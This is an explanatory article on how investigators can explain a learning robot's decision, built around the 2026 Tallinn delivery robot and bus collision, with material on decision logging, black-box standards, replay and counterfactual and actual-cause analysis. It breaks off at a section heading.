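# Explaining why a learning robot made a particular decision

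## The question and the machine it is asked about

A learning robot is a robot whose behaviour comes at least partly from training. Engineers give a program data or practice, and an automatic procedure adjusts the program until its results improve. When such a robot does something harmful or odd, people ask its makers why. The cause may be the situation the robot faced, the trained program, the history of its training, or settings that people fixed beforehand. Usually several of these contribute, which makes the question hard to answer.

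In a recent case, at about 6 p.m. on Monday 26 October 2026, in the dark and in rush-hour traffic, a delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing at the junction of Luise and Tehnika streets in Tallinn, Estonia. The municipal transport company, Tallinn Transport (TLT), said that the light was red and that the driver of a city bus and other road users had confirmed this. The driver braked hard, and the bus hit the robot. Standing passengers fell. *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn*, published by the Estonian public broadcaster's ERR News, reports that TLT put the number of injured at up to nine. Starship Technologies, an Estonian company, developed and operates the robot, which was making deliveries for the platform Bolt.

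### What the company has said so far

Starship's head of operations, Pepe Aaviksoo, gave reasons before the company had finished investigating. El Cronista, an Argentine newspaper, reported five. It was dark, and a lit billboard stood behind the traffic lights. The pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up from where the robot stood, which made them harder to identify. The robot's light sensor did not work properly. No vehicles were approaching the robot, which may have influenced its decision to cross.

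The first three reasons describe the street, and the fourth describes the machine. The fifth is different because it suggests that both the traffic and the signal influenced the decision. Aaviksoo hedged several of the reasons with "may", so they are best read as possible explanations.

In Spanish coverage of the same story, El Cronista's *Un robot de reparto cruzó en rojo, chocó y huyó* and Xataka's *Un robot de reparto provoca un accidente con nueve heridos en Tallin* report a failure of the robot's "light sensitivity" rather than a sensor fault. A broken sensor is a hardware fault, probably confined to one robot, and a technician could find it on a workbench. Poor sensitivity to light could be a camera setting or a weakness in the trained software, which every robot running the same version would share. Aaviksoo also said that the improvements would be primarily to software, according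 to ERR News' *Starship plans software changes to improve delivery robots' safety*. That fits the second explanation somewhat better, though engineers can also use software to compensate for a weak sensor.

All five reasons belong to a post-hoc explanation, an account produced after the decision by a method that played no part in making it. Such an account may still be faithful, meaning that it reports what actually produced the decision. Checking this takes evidence that Starship has so far not published, though Aaviksoo told ERR News that the company would share the findings of its internal investigation with the public and the police. On 6 November, Wilkins (2026) still had only the company's explanation to report in *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries*. In late November, the case's entry in The Machine Record, a public register of robot incidents, was based only on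 press reports, with no regulator or court documents (*A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*). Starship had meanwhile routed its robots away from the junction.

TLT also complained that the robot drove off before the police arrived, which raises a second "why?". Aaviksoo disputes the complaint. He told ERR News that the robot contacted Starship's back office, whose task was to move it off the road, and that it stayed at the scene for about ten minutes. If he is right, a person may have chosen the movement that TLT described as fleeing. A decision here means selecting one action or plan at a moment when the robot could have produced another. Entering the crossing and leaving the roadway were separate decisions, and the software may not have made both.

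### From sensors to motors

Most learning robots work in a loop that starts with sensor readings and repeats many times a second. Starship's robots carry several cameras, and delivery robots in general combine cameras with other sensors and satellite positioning, as Engadget's *The biggest issues with delivery robots are exactly what you'd think* explains. A camera produces a grid of numbers for brightness and colour, with nothing in it labelled "traffic light".

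Perception software turns those numbers into estimates, for example that there is a signal at a certain spot, that it is probably green, and that a car is approaching from the left. The policy, a learned function, then maps what the robot senses, and any internal memory, to an action such as "go" or "wait". Motor controllers convert the action into currents for the wheels. The robot moves a little, the cameras record a slightly different scene, and the loop repeats. Some designers merge perception and policy into one network that maps camera images directly to movement. Others keep them separate and add hand-written rules on top, such as an emergency stop.

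It helps to know at which stage something went wrong, but the robot's outward behaviour may not show this. In 2017 a Starship robot and a car collided on another Tallinn crossing. According to Delfi's *Kristiines põrkasid kokku pakirobot ja auto, seaduse järgi oli robotil eesõigus*, Allan Martinson, then a Starship executive, told a newspaper that the sensor had detected the car, but the robot drove on because it had a green light and the right of way. On his account, perception worked, and the explanation lies in how the robot acted on a correct estimate. In Aaviksoo's 2026 account, the main problem arose a stage earlier, when the robot read the signal. A bystander would have seen much the same thing both times, a small robot rolling into the path of a vehicle.

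The policy is also not always in charge. Starship's office team can take over a robot, although nobody watches the robots constantly. There are several thousand of them, and Aaviksoo called permanent monitoring neither physically possible nor economically sustainable. The robots also have a simple back-up computer whose only purpose is to get a failing robot to the far side of a street, according to Hindustan Times' *Robots could soon be delivering your pizza*. Before anyone explains why the policy chose an action, someone therefore has to check that the action didn't come from the office team or the back-up computer.

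### How a policy is learned

A policy contains adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Engineers write π(a | o) for the probability that the policy gives to action a when the robot observes o. Training changes the weights, and so changes those probabilities. There are two main ways to train a policy.

In reinforcement learning, engineers write a formula that scores what happens. A delivery robot might earn 10 points for arriving, lose 1,000 for a collision and lose 0.01 for every second of delay. The robot then makes a very large number of trips, mostly in simulation. Coco Robotics, a competitor of Starship, has its newest robot practise in a digital replica of the city, according to Jones (2026), in *Coco's new delivery robot is hitting the streets*. After each batch of trips, the training procedure adds up the points and adjusts the weights slightly, so that actions from high-scoring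 trips become more probable and actions from low-scoring trips less so. The engineers set the penalty for a collision relative to a minute's delay, but they don't specify how much a blurred signal should count against an empty road. Training determines that from which actions happened to score well.

In learning by demonstration, or imitation learning, a person steers the robot while it records pairs of observations (what the cameras showed) and actions (what the driver did). Training then adjusts the weights to make the recorded actions as probable as possible, by minimising the sum of −log π(a | o) over all the recorded pairs. The recordings show what the driver did but not why. Suppose the drivers nearly always crossed when the light was green and the road was empty. The data then can't show which of the two they relied on, and a policy that relies on the green light, the empty road or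 some mixture will fit the recordings about equally well.

Many developers combine the methods, starting with demonstrations and refining with reward. Aaviksoo did not say in these press reports which methods Starship used, or whether a trained network or a hand-written rule made the final decision at the junction.

Either way, no line of the resulting program states the rule the robot follows. The code engineers wrote for the network essentially multiplies the inputs by the weights, adds up the results, and passes them to the next layer. The same code would run a robot that waits at a red light and one that drives through it. The two robots differ in their weights, which nobody typed in. In a conventional program, an investigator could search for the line "cross if the road is clear" and check whether its condition held at the time, but a learned policy has no such line, even if the robot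 behaves exactly as though it did.

### Rather than what?

People who ask why a robot did something nearly always have an alternative in mind. They are asking a contrastive question, "why this action rather than that one?", and what counts as an answer depends largely on the alternative.

*Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning*, by Brandão, Canal and colleagues, works this out for motion planners, programs that search for a low-cost path that respects constraints such as not hitting the furniture. A user asks why the planner returned path A rather than path B, which they expected. The answer may be that A has a lower cost, that B breaks a constraint, that a search parameter kept the planner from finding B, or that the robot's body or something in its surroundings ruled B out.

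In one of their simulations, a robot with an arm had ten seconds to plan a reach towards a shelf, and the user asked why the path did not pass to the left of the table. The program searched again with more time until it found a path close to the user's, and reported that a 30-second budget would have produced it. In another simulation, the planner could not find a way to grasp a water tap. The program reported that the task would become feasible if the limit on how far the arm moved between successive points were removed and the target were moved 0.15 metres.

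Both answers name a change that would have produced what the user expected, but they also depend on which changes the program considered. The prototype that explained the shelf task tested only time budgets. When the other prototype failed to find a path, the user chose in advance whether the explanation would cover constraints or the search's starting point. There may have been other true answers that neither program would have found. Planners are also an easy case, because people wrote the cost formula and anyone can compute the costs of A and B. A learned policy seldom has anything so easy to inspect.

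The Tallinn collision looks different under different contrasts. If the question is why the robot crossed rather than waited, a misread signal is a reasonable reply. But Aaviksoo also said that the company's robots had successfully passed this same junction more than 4,000 times, a figure that the German news agency dpa carried in Rhein-Zeitung's *Lieferroboter baut Unfall mit Bus und fährt weiter* (2026). Now one can ask why it happened this time rather than on the other occasions. The position of the signals can't answer that alone, because it was presumably the same on earlier trips by that route. Darkness and the billboard can't either, if some of those trips took place on dark evenings with the billboard lit. Something must have differed that night, or several ordinary conditions must have coincided. (The figure has a weakness of its own. Aaviksoo did not define "successfully", and a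 robot that crossed on red with nobody coming might well have counted as a success.)

The people who ask also want different things from the answer. An engineer at Starship needs to know what to change, so it is useful to compare the robot with one that would have waited, and the answer has to be specific enough to test. "It was dark" doesn't help, because the engineer can't change that.

An injured passenger's compensation does not depend on the robot's reasons. Lauri Potsepp of the Estonian Motor Insurance Bureau told ERR News that a passenger who falls when a bus brakes can claim from the bus's insurer, whoever caused the accident. The reasons matter afterwards, when the insurer works out what each party should have done to prevent the accident and may seek the money back from the robot's owner. The passenger may still want an explanation, and her question may well be about people, such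 as why anyone let a robot that could misread this signal cross here by itself. An answer would name a configuration choice, meaning a setting or design option that people fixed before the robot made its decision.

Maria Pashkevich, who heads the road safety department of Estonia's Transport Administration, said that a delivery robot crossing a road must make sure that it is safe to do so, give way, and not endanger others. As a regulator, she compares what the robot did with what the rules required, and she also has reason to ask whether the rest of the fleet would do the same. Andrei Novikov, a TLT board member, blamed the robot before anyone had explained the incident. "The robot is at fault in any case," he told ERR News, adding that the police would probably investigate why it happened.

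### An invented robot at a crossing

The Tallinn robot's internal numbers are not public, so the arithmetic below uses an invented robot. It is far simpler than any real robot and is not a model of the one in Tallinn.

Its perception software produces two outputs. One is a signal reading between 0 and 1, close to 1 for a clear green and close to 0 for a clear red. The other is a yes or no on whether the road looks empty. The policy combines them into a score:

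score = 0.6 × (signal reading) + 0.4 × (1 if the road looks empty, else 0)

The robot crosses if the score is 0.70 or more and otherwise waits. Training produced the weights 0.6 and 0.4, and engineers chose the threshold.

One night the pedestrian light was red, but the signal reading was 0.55 and the road looked empty. The score was 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 = 0.73, and the robot crossed. The table shows that decision and three variations, each with one change.

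| Case | Signal reading | Road looks empty | Threshold | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| That night | 0.55 | yes | 0.70 | 0.73 | crosses |
| Signal read as red | 0.20 | yes | 0.70 | 0.52 | waits |
| Busy road | 0.55 | no | 0.70 | 0.33 | waits |
| Stricter threshold | 0.55 | yes | 0.75 | 0.73 | waits |

The robot's decision to cross has three true explanations, and none of them replaces the others. It crossed because it misread the signal, and it would have waited if the reading had been 0.20. It also crossed because the road looked empty, and it would have waited if the road had looked busy. The third explanation is that the engineers set the threshold at 0.70 rather than 0.75.

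The empty road supplied 0.40 of the 0.73, and the signal supplied 0.33. Neither amount reaches 0.70 without the other, so the road's larger share does not make it the real reason. There is a formal literature on what counts as a cause of one particular event.

The formula also has consequences that nobody wrote down as rules. When the road is empty, the robot crosses at any signal reading of 0.50 or more. When the road is busy, even a perfect green gives a score of only 0.60, which is below the threshold, so the robot never crosses in front of traffic, including traffic that has stopped to let it pass. Anyone who can see the two weights and the threshold can work out both consequences in a minute.

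Nobody can explain a real policy's decision this way, by reading the policy. It has millions of parameters or more, and its input may be a whole camera image, with hundreds of thousands of values, rather than two numbers. There may be no single place in the network that holds a "signal reading", and no weight that represents the empty road. An investigator can still change something and see whether the robot would have waited, but first needs to know what the robot's inputs were that night, which depends on what it recorded.

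## Establishing what the robot decided, from its records and by replay

To explain why a robot crossed on red, an investigator first has to find out which component determined the outcome, and when. It could have been the perception software, the policy, the office team, the motor controller or the safety layer (any rules or back-up computer that can overrule the policy). The motor controller, for example, may have braked too late after a correct decision to wait.

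It usually makes sense to work backwards from the wheels, comparing each component's input with its output. If the policy's output was "wait" and the wheels turned anyway, the policy does not explain the crossing. If its output was "go" but the signal reading it received was wrong, the investigator also has to look at perception.

The moment of decision is hard to find because the loop runs so fast that a robot entering a crossing has already produced "go" many times in a row. If it moves at 1.5 metres per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared, it needs 1.5² ÷ (2 × 1), or about 1.1 metres, to stop. A "wait" any closer to the kerb than that comes too late, so the decision that mattered came earlier than a bystander would think.

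Video can also mislead by missing the cause of a failure. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated robot that placed a can in a basket and let go. Within one 4-millisecond step of the simulation, the can's speed rose from 0.2 to 22 metres per second while no part of the robot touched it. The can flew out, and the test counted this as the policy's failure. The physics software had caused the jump in speed, but because this happened between two camera frames, a video shows only the can flying out. On five tasks of this kind, 40 of the policy's 44 failures contained such an event.

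### What the robot has to record

To follow an outcome through the components, an investigator needs these records:

- **Raw sensor data**, before any software has processed it. Without the camera image, nobody can tell whether the perception software misread a clear picture or received a bad one.
- **Internal memory.** A policy that remembers earlier images may respond differently to the same image on two occasions.
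- **Candidate actions and their scores.** These reveal how close the robot came to doing something else. The invented robot's 0.73, for example, was only just above its threshold of 0.70.
- **Software and weight versions**, without which nobody can rerun the same policy.
- **Random seeds.** Some policies draw their action at random from the probabilities they compute. The seed is the number that starts the random generator, and the same seed gives the same draws.
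- **Overrides**, including the action that the policy had chosen before the safety layer replaced it.
- **Operator commands**, with the time at which each one reached the robot.

Camera images take up most of the space. At about 300 kilobytes per image and ten images per second, one camera fills roughly 11 gigabytes an hour. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to record only some images and delete old ones.

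### The ethical black box

In 2017 the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. They called it an ethical black box because they thought it irresponsible to deploy social robots, which interact directly with people, without one. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft standard. Data flows only from the robot to the box, so that the recording can't change the robot's behaviour.

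The draft has one record that identifies the robot, its maker and a responsible person, and another that counts what the box contains. The other records hold operational data, such as motor positions, infrared readings, camera images and typed or spoken commands. There is also a field for a decision code and a reason. In the draft's example, a small wheeled robot logs code 0020 with the reason "obstacle detected" as it turns left. The robot's own software supplies the reason, so an investigator must check whether it reflects how the robot actually made the decision.

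Grieman, a researcher on the same project, wrote in *How do we investigate when a robot causes an accident?* that the box is built to record all the information that the robot acts on. The draft standard demands much less. In the operational records, nearly every field is optional, including the decision code, and a robot could comply while logging little more than the time and a checksum. (A checksum is a number computed from a record's contents, which helps to detect damage. The draft's type does not protect against tampering, since anyone who alters a record can compute a new one.)

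The suggested recording rates are also low. By default the box stores motor positions and short-range sensor readings every 2 seconds, and it may store camera images only every 10 seconds. At 1.5 metres per second, a robot travels 15 metres between images, which is enough to cross many streets. An investigator could use such a log to work out roughly where the robot went and when, but the log would probably not contain the image the policy acted on.

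Time stamps can also be wrong. The draft stores the robot's own time next to the box's time, in case they differ. In its sample log, the operator's "Run" command appears among records written about ten seconds after the earlier "Halt" command, but both commands have the same time stamp, 08:40:27. This is presumably a copying error, but in a real case an investigator who sorted the log by time would conclude that someone had stopped and restarted the robot at the same instant.

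### What law and standards would secure

The European Union's Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 contains several logging duties. It replaces the Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027, according to tekom Europe (2023), an association for technical communication. It therefore did not yet apply when the robot and the bus collided in Tallinn.

Under the regulation, a machine must identify the installed software it needs to operate safely and collect evidence of any intervention in its software or change to its configuration. A log must cover such interventions, and the versions of safety software uploaded after the machine went on the market, for five years after each upload. For machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with some autonomy, a record of how software-based safety systems made safety-related decisions must also be kept for one year.

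| Item | Draft black box standard | Machinery Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor data | Optional | Not named |
| Internal memory | No field | Not named |
| Candidate actions and scores | Optional code for the chosen action only | Perhaps, as data on safety-related decisions |
| Software and weight versions | Optional robot version number | Yes for safety software, less clear for a policy's weights |
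| Random seeds | No field | Not named |
| Overrides | Possible as a decision code | Probably, if a software-based safety system made them |
| Operator commands | Optional | Interventions in software, but apparently not driving commands |

The draft standard also lets manufacturers define fields of their own, so a willing manufacturer could add everything that the table lists as missing.

Whether the one-year record covers a robot's decision depends largely on what counts as a safety system. Suppose a delivery robot has a learned policy and a separate emergency stop. The manufacturer might argue that only the emergency stop performs a safety function, in which case the record would cover the stop but might not cover the policy's choice to enter the crossing. It is also unclear whether "self-evolving" includes a policy whose weights are fixed after training.

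Under the regulation, the five-year log and the one-year record may be used only to show that the machine conforms to the rules, after a national authority has made a reasoned request. These provisions give an injured bus passenger no right to see either.

An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It obliges the European Commission to add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, these requirements must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect several articles of the EU's AI Act, including Article 19 on the logs that AI systems generate automatically. The Commission's wording will determine how many more items on the list this secures.

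IEEE 7001-2021, a voluntary standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, by contrast defines levels of transparency for different groups, including accident investigators, and lets those who specify a system choose the level. Conformity alone therefore does not guarantee any particular item in the table. A buyer who wants raw sensor data or weight versions has to ask which level the robot meets, and would do better to write those items into the contract.

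### Reading the log alongside witnesses

Even a good log records only part of an accident. In *Robot Accident Investigation*, Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) propose a four-stage procedure: gather information, establish the facts, draw conclusions and put remedies into practice. To establish the facts, they use why-because analysis, in which investigators draw a graph that traces the accident back to the events and conditions that led to it. For each link, the investigators ask whether the later event would still have happened without the earlier one. The graph also includes things that should have happened but did not.

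They illustrate the method with an invented case. An elderly woman, Rose, falls in her flat, and her care robot does not raise the alarm. A paramedic sees it wandering aimlessly. The log has no entry for a fall. The robot had repeatedly lost its connection to the hub that passed on data from the home's sensors, and its own sensors were producing errors, almost certainly because a cleaner kept wiping them with disinfectant. The robot never had to choose between calling for help and staying silent, because it had no information that Rose had fallen. The log also records that the robot had asked aloud for help with its connection, but Rose probably didn't understand the problem.

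Winfield, Webb and colleagues tried out the approach on people by staging an accident in Bristol in February 2024 (*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, 2024). Volunteers acted the parts, and two investigators arrived afterwards without knowing the script. A warehouse worker, "Paul", wore a powered exoskeleton, a robot strapped to his arms that helped him lift. He got into a scuffle with his supervisor, "Mike", who fell. Later Paul went on lifting alone, and a box fell on his face. A black box recorded 12 values per second, but an unplanned fault kept it from recording any data from the muscle sensors.

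Mike said that Paul had used the exoskeleton to push him, and Paul denied it. The log showed no arm movement at the time, which supports Paul, but the investigators had low confidence in this conclusion because the muscle data were missing. The log may also have recorded movement too infrequently to capture a shove, which can take less than a second.

The investigators had high confidence in their explanation of the falling box. Every value in the log dropped to zero, which they took as a loss of power. Winfield and colleagues call this "clear and unambiguous evidence". "Unambiguous" is too strong, because a faulty recorder could also produce a row of zeros. For that reason, they rightly recommend that the recorder regularly log a "heartbeat", an entry meaning that the robot is powered up and working. The witnesses' accounts also point to a loss of power. Paul said that the exoskeleton had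 stopped responding, and the paramedic could not move his arm because the device was stiff, neither of which a faulty recorder would explain. The organisers had planned a power cut, so the investigators' conclusion was correct.

The investigators said afterwards that they should have read the log before the interviews so that they could ask more specific questions. They also saw a risk in this, because a log can be persuasive but incomplete. One way to limit that risk would be to take each witness's free account first, then read the log, and then go back with questions. The investigators also found the muscle-sensor and control data hard to interpret, and wanted a tool to plot the values or play them back.

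### Replaying the decision

Once the investigator knows roughly when the policy acted, they can use a replay to test whether the policy produced the action in the log. The replay takes four steps.

1. Load the software and weights that the robot was using, preferably on the same model of computer.
2. Restore the policy's internal memory as it was just before the decision. If the robot did not store it, start from the last time the memory was empty and feed in every input since.
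3. Feed in the recorded inputs, in the order in which the policy received them.
4. Compare the resulting actions and scores with the log.

For the invented robot at the crossing, a replay with a signal reading of 0.55 and an empty road gives a score of 0.73 and the action "cross". Both match the log, which is good evidence that the policy made the choice. If the replay gives "wait" instead, either the investigator has restored something incorrectly or something other than the policy, such as an override, sent the robot across.

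One matching action does not prove much when the robot has only two to choose from. The investigator should also compare the scores and replay a few hundred cycles before and after the decision. The next check is to run the perception software on the stored camera image. If it again produces 0.55 for a red light, the misreading is repeatable and engineers can study it. If it produces 0.20, the policy may have received a reading from a different image, or the software may have changed since.

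Such a replay uses only inputs that the robot actually received, so it cannot show which of them affected the decision. To find out, the investigator has to change an input and run the decision again.

### Why a replay can fail

The simplest reason is that the data no longer exist. Like a flight recorder, the ethical black box overwrites its oldest records when it is full. At the draft standard's suggested rates, a box with room for 400 records holds about eleven minutes. A robot that carries on working after an accident can therefore erase the record of it. (How long the Tallinn robot's logs last is not public.)

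Updates cause a similar problem. After an accident, a company will want to improve its software quickly and may install new weights on the whole fleet. A replay then tests a different policy unless somebody has kept the old weights. Recording the version number is not enough if the company has deleted that version's files.

A policy that samples its actions at random may choose a different action on replay, even if everything else is correct. If it gives "cross" a probability of 0.9, about one replay in ten will produce "wait". The investigator can reproduce the exact draw with the seed and the number of draws the robot had already made. Without them, the investigator can still compute the 0.9 probability and say that crossing was the likely action.

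Timing between processes is harder to restore. Many robots run perception, policy and control as separate programs that exchange messages, and the policy uses whichever reading arrived last. If the invented robot's perception software had been a few milliseconds slower, the policy might have used the previous reading. If that reading had been 0.48, the score would have been 0.6 × 0.48 + 0.4 = 0.688, and the robot would have waited. A list of everything the sensors produced does not show which reading the policy used, so the log must identify it.

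*Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that 30 runs of a driving simulation with identical settings gave different results, even without artificial sensor noise. It names asynchronous programs, whose computing time varied from run to run, as one of two main causes.

Arithmetic can also make a replay differ from the original run. Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. If a machine that keeps only three digits adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds to 101. Graphics processors, which run most large neural networks, carry out many operations at once and may not always finish them in the same order. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards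 (NEAR)* (2025) gives this as the reason a fixed seed does not guarantee identical runs in Isaac Gym, a widely used robot simulator.

These differences start tiny but can grow when the robot's actions affect what it sees next. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran the same policies from the same starting points, changing only the computer's main processor or graphics processor.

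| Test tasks and policy | What changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, OpenVLA-OFT | Main processor | Simulator state differed in 10 of 10 tasks; images and actions in 5 |
| LIBERO, OpenVLA-OFT | Graphics processor | Actions differed from step 10, and later the outcome signal too |
| CALVIN, GR-1 | Main processor | No difference in 50 pairs of runs |
| CALVIN, GR-1 | Graphics processor | Actions differed from step 0 |
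| SimplerEnv, CogACT | Main processor | Actions differed from step 0, the outcome signal from step 38 |
| SimplerEnv, CogACT | Graphics processor | Actions differed from step 0, but both runs failed anyway |

In one LIBERO task, they traced a difference from inside the simulator at step 0 to the camera images at step 54, the robot's actions at step 58, and the success signal at step 88. The difference grew mainly where the bowl the robot was handling touched other things. Repeated runs on the same machine produced identical recorded data.

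An investigator can remove a large source of variation by using the original computer or one of the same model. Replaying a single decision from recorded inputs is also much more reliable than having the robot act out the whole scene, because small errors can't affect the next image. A rounding difference in the seventh decimal place won't turn 0.73 into 0.69, but it could matter if the original score was almost exactly 0.70, which is another reason to log scores.

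Repeatability also depends on how engineers build the system. *GPUSimBench* (2026) compares simulators that run on graphics processors and reports no variation between repeated runs for some and measurable variation for others. With *GzDRL* (2026), a version of the Gazebo simulator designed for repeatable experiments, five training runs with the same seed produced learning curves that coincided.

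Outside a simulator, nobody can restore a scene this precisely. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) reports twelve pairs of tests on a low-cost robot arm, each pair with the same trained policy and the same ten object placements. The policies did not score the same both times. So if an engineer takes the Tallinn robot back to the junction at 6 p.m. and it waits at the red light, that does not show that the misreading never happened.

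### After the first changed action

Recorded inputs are valid only while the replayed robot does what the real one did. If the replayed robot waits at the kerb but the real one rolled onto the road, the next recorded image is wrong because it was taken from the road. To continue, the investigator needs a simulator that generates what the robot would have seen from the kerb and models how other road users would have moved.

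The simulator itself can then determine the outcome, as it did with the can and the basket. Zhou and colleagues traced that failure to a fixed threshold in PhysX, the physics software. The threshold made PhysX report that the can overlapped the basket wall by about two centimetres when they were not touching. PhysX then corrected the overlap in one step, which threw the can out.

They could show this because they could repeat a run exactly. Their tool rebuilds the scene from its seed and applies the recorded motor commands from the first step. Starting from a saved state halfway through doesn't work as well, because in PhysX the objects drift by millimetres to centimetres once they have touched. This method never runs the policy, so it shows what the commands led to but can't explain why the policy chose them. Recording in this much detail is also slow. In one simulator it added 7.5 to 11.6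 milliseconds to every 4-millisecond step, which is acceptable in simulation but too slow for a robot in traffic.

The researchers kept the commands fixed and slowed down the correction just before each can or bowl flew off. Of the 40 failures that contained such an event, 21 became successes. The other 19 still failed, so finding a simulator error in a failed run did not prove that the error had caused the failure. The change also turned 10 of 19 successes into failures, because some objects had landed in the right place only after the simulator threw them. As a check, the researchers applied the same change to 133 runs without such an event, and no outcome changed.

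An investigator simulating a road accident can also use this check. If the robot hits the bus under one plausible setting for tyre grip and misses it under another, the simulation is inconclusive.

Replay is harder to interpret when the policy runs again and chooses new actions. Zhou and colleagues treat individual runs of this kind as no longer comparable with the recording. The investigator can repeat the simulation a thousand times and report that the robot avoided the bus in, say, 940 runs. If the simulator is accurate enough, that figure estimates how often the robot would avoid a bus in conditions like those at the junction, but it can't establish what would have happened that evening.

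## Testing which features of the situation made the difference

Rerunning a decision with one thing changed, to see whether the outcome changes, is called a counterfactual test.

*Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (Johnson, 1994) described Debrief, a program that automated such tests to explain the decisions of TacAir-Soar, a simulated fighter pilot. The pilot followed written rules, which fired more than 6,000 times in a typical run. Earlier explanation programs had paraphrased such rules, which gave users too many programming details and too few reasons. Debrief ignored the rules and instead changed what the pilot knew about the situation, then checked what the pilot did. This method also works for a learned policy.

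During a mission, Debrief stored the contents of the pilot's memory at each decision. If a user later asked why the pilot had started using its weapons, Debrief restored that situation, disconnected the pilot from the flight simulator and checked that it made the same decision again. It then removed items from the situation one by one. If the pilot chose a different action, the missing item had mattered. The weapons decision took seven reruns. Two showed that the enemy aircraft was relevant, and five identified the relevant facts about it, for example that it was known to be hostile and that the rules of engagement allowed an attack. Debrief also reported that the pilot might have flown closer instead.

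US Naval Reserve fighter pilots who tried Debrief found its explanations very helpful for checking the simulated pilot's behaviour. They also kept asking about the beliefs behind a decision, so Johnson added a way to ask about those.

Debrief could miss a reason that was the absence of something, unless the programmers had recorded the absence explicitly, for example as "unknown". This matters for the Tallinn robot, because one of the reasons Aaviksoo gave was that no vehicles were approaching. To test that reason, an investigator would have to add a vehicle to the scene rather than delete something, and choose the vehicle's position and speed.

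### When removing one thing changes nothing

Debrief used the but-for test. One event is a but-for cause of another if both happened and the second would not have happened without the first. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) traces this definition to the philosopher David Lewis. The invented robot's signal reading of 0.55 passes the test, because the robot would have waited if the reading had been 0.20.

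Now suppose that this robot has a camera and a radar, and that its software treats the road as empty if either sensor reports an empty road, although a cautious engineer would require both. That night, both sensors reported an empty road.

| Change | Signal reading | Camera | Radar | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | empty | empty | 0.73 | crosses |
| Camera report removed | 0.55 | none | empty | 0.73 | crosses |
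| Radar report removed | 0.55 | empty | none | 0.73 | crosses |
| Both reports removed | 0.55 | none | none | 0.33 | waits |
| Signal read as red | 0.20 | empty | empty | 0.52 | waits |

An investigator who removes one report at a time will conclude that neither mattered, but the robot would have waited if both had been removed. This is overdetermination, where an outcome has more than one cause and each would have been enough. In the standard example, two arsonists each drop a lit match in a forest when one match would have started the fire, so neither arsonist is a but-for cause of it.

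A back-up can hide a cause in a similar way. In an example from Lewis, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Her throw broke the bottle, but it fails the but-for test because Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle without it. Philosophers call this preemption. The same problem would arise if the robot used the radar only when the camera gave no answer. Removing the camera's report would make the robot use the radar, and the score would stay at 0.73.

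### Actual causes and degrees of responsibility

In 2005 the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of "actual cause" that deals with such cases, and Halpern revised it in 2015. An actual cause is a cause of one particular event. Even if statistics from thousands of crossings show that robots misread signals more often in the dark, darkness might have made no difference on a given evening.

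The definition needs a causal model, which consists of variables and equations that state how they depend on each other. For the robot with two sensors, the equations are:

road looks empty = 1 if the camera or the radar reports an empty road, else 0

score = 0.6 × (signal reading) + 0.4 × (road looks empty)

robot crosses if score ≥ 0.70

Under the revised definition, whose second condition follows *From Concepts to Actual Causes* (2026), a set of features is an actual cause of an outcome if:

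1. the features had the values in question, and the outcome occurred;
2. the outcome would have been different if those features had had other values while certain other variables (possibly none) kept the values they actually had;
3. no smaller part of the set meets the second condition.

Under the revised definition, the camera and radar reports together are an actual cause of the crossing, and each report is part of that cause, because the robot waits if both are missing but still crosses if only one is missing. Under the 2005 version, each report would be a cause by itself, because the investigator may also set other variables to values they did not have.

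The second condition also handles the back-up radar. That night, the camera returned a report and the robot never consulted the radar. If the investigator removes the camera's report and keeps the radar unconsulted, the score falls to 0.33, so the camera's report was an actual cause and the radar played no part. This test requires access to the software. Covering the sensors alone would not distinguish the two designs, because either robot would cross unless both sensors were covered.

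Hana Chockler and Halpern added a measure called the degree of responsibility. A feature's degree is 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest necessary set that contains it. A necessary set is one whose features would all have had to change together to change the outcome. The camera and the radar each get 1/2, and the signal reading gets 1 because changing it alone is enough. *From Concepts to Actual Causes* also counts the variables that the investigator holds fixed, so the camera in the back-up design would get 1/2 too. The measure does not assess blame. If ten sensors had all reported an empty road, each report would get 1/10, even if the engineers had known that one of the sensors was faulty.

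An investigator may also want to know which features were enough to produce the outcome. A sufficient explanation is a set of features that reproduces the outcome when all other features are at neutral values, but no longer does so if any feature is removed from the set. Suppose the neutral values are a signal reading of 0 and no report of an empty road. The signal reading and the camera report then give 0.73, so they are a sufficient explanation. The signal reading and the radar report are another. The two sensor reports without the signal reading give only 0.40, and the robot waits.

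Engineers can use a sufficient explanation to reproduce a failure, but to avoid it they need to know what was necessary for it to happen. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) treats these as separate tasks. Correcting the invented robot's signal reading would have kept it at the kerb, but correcting the camera would not have, even though the camera report is part of a sufficient explanation.

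### A simulated car and 32 crashes

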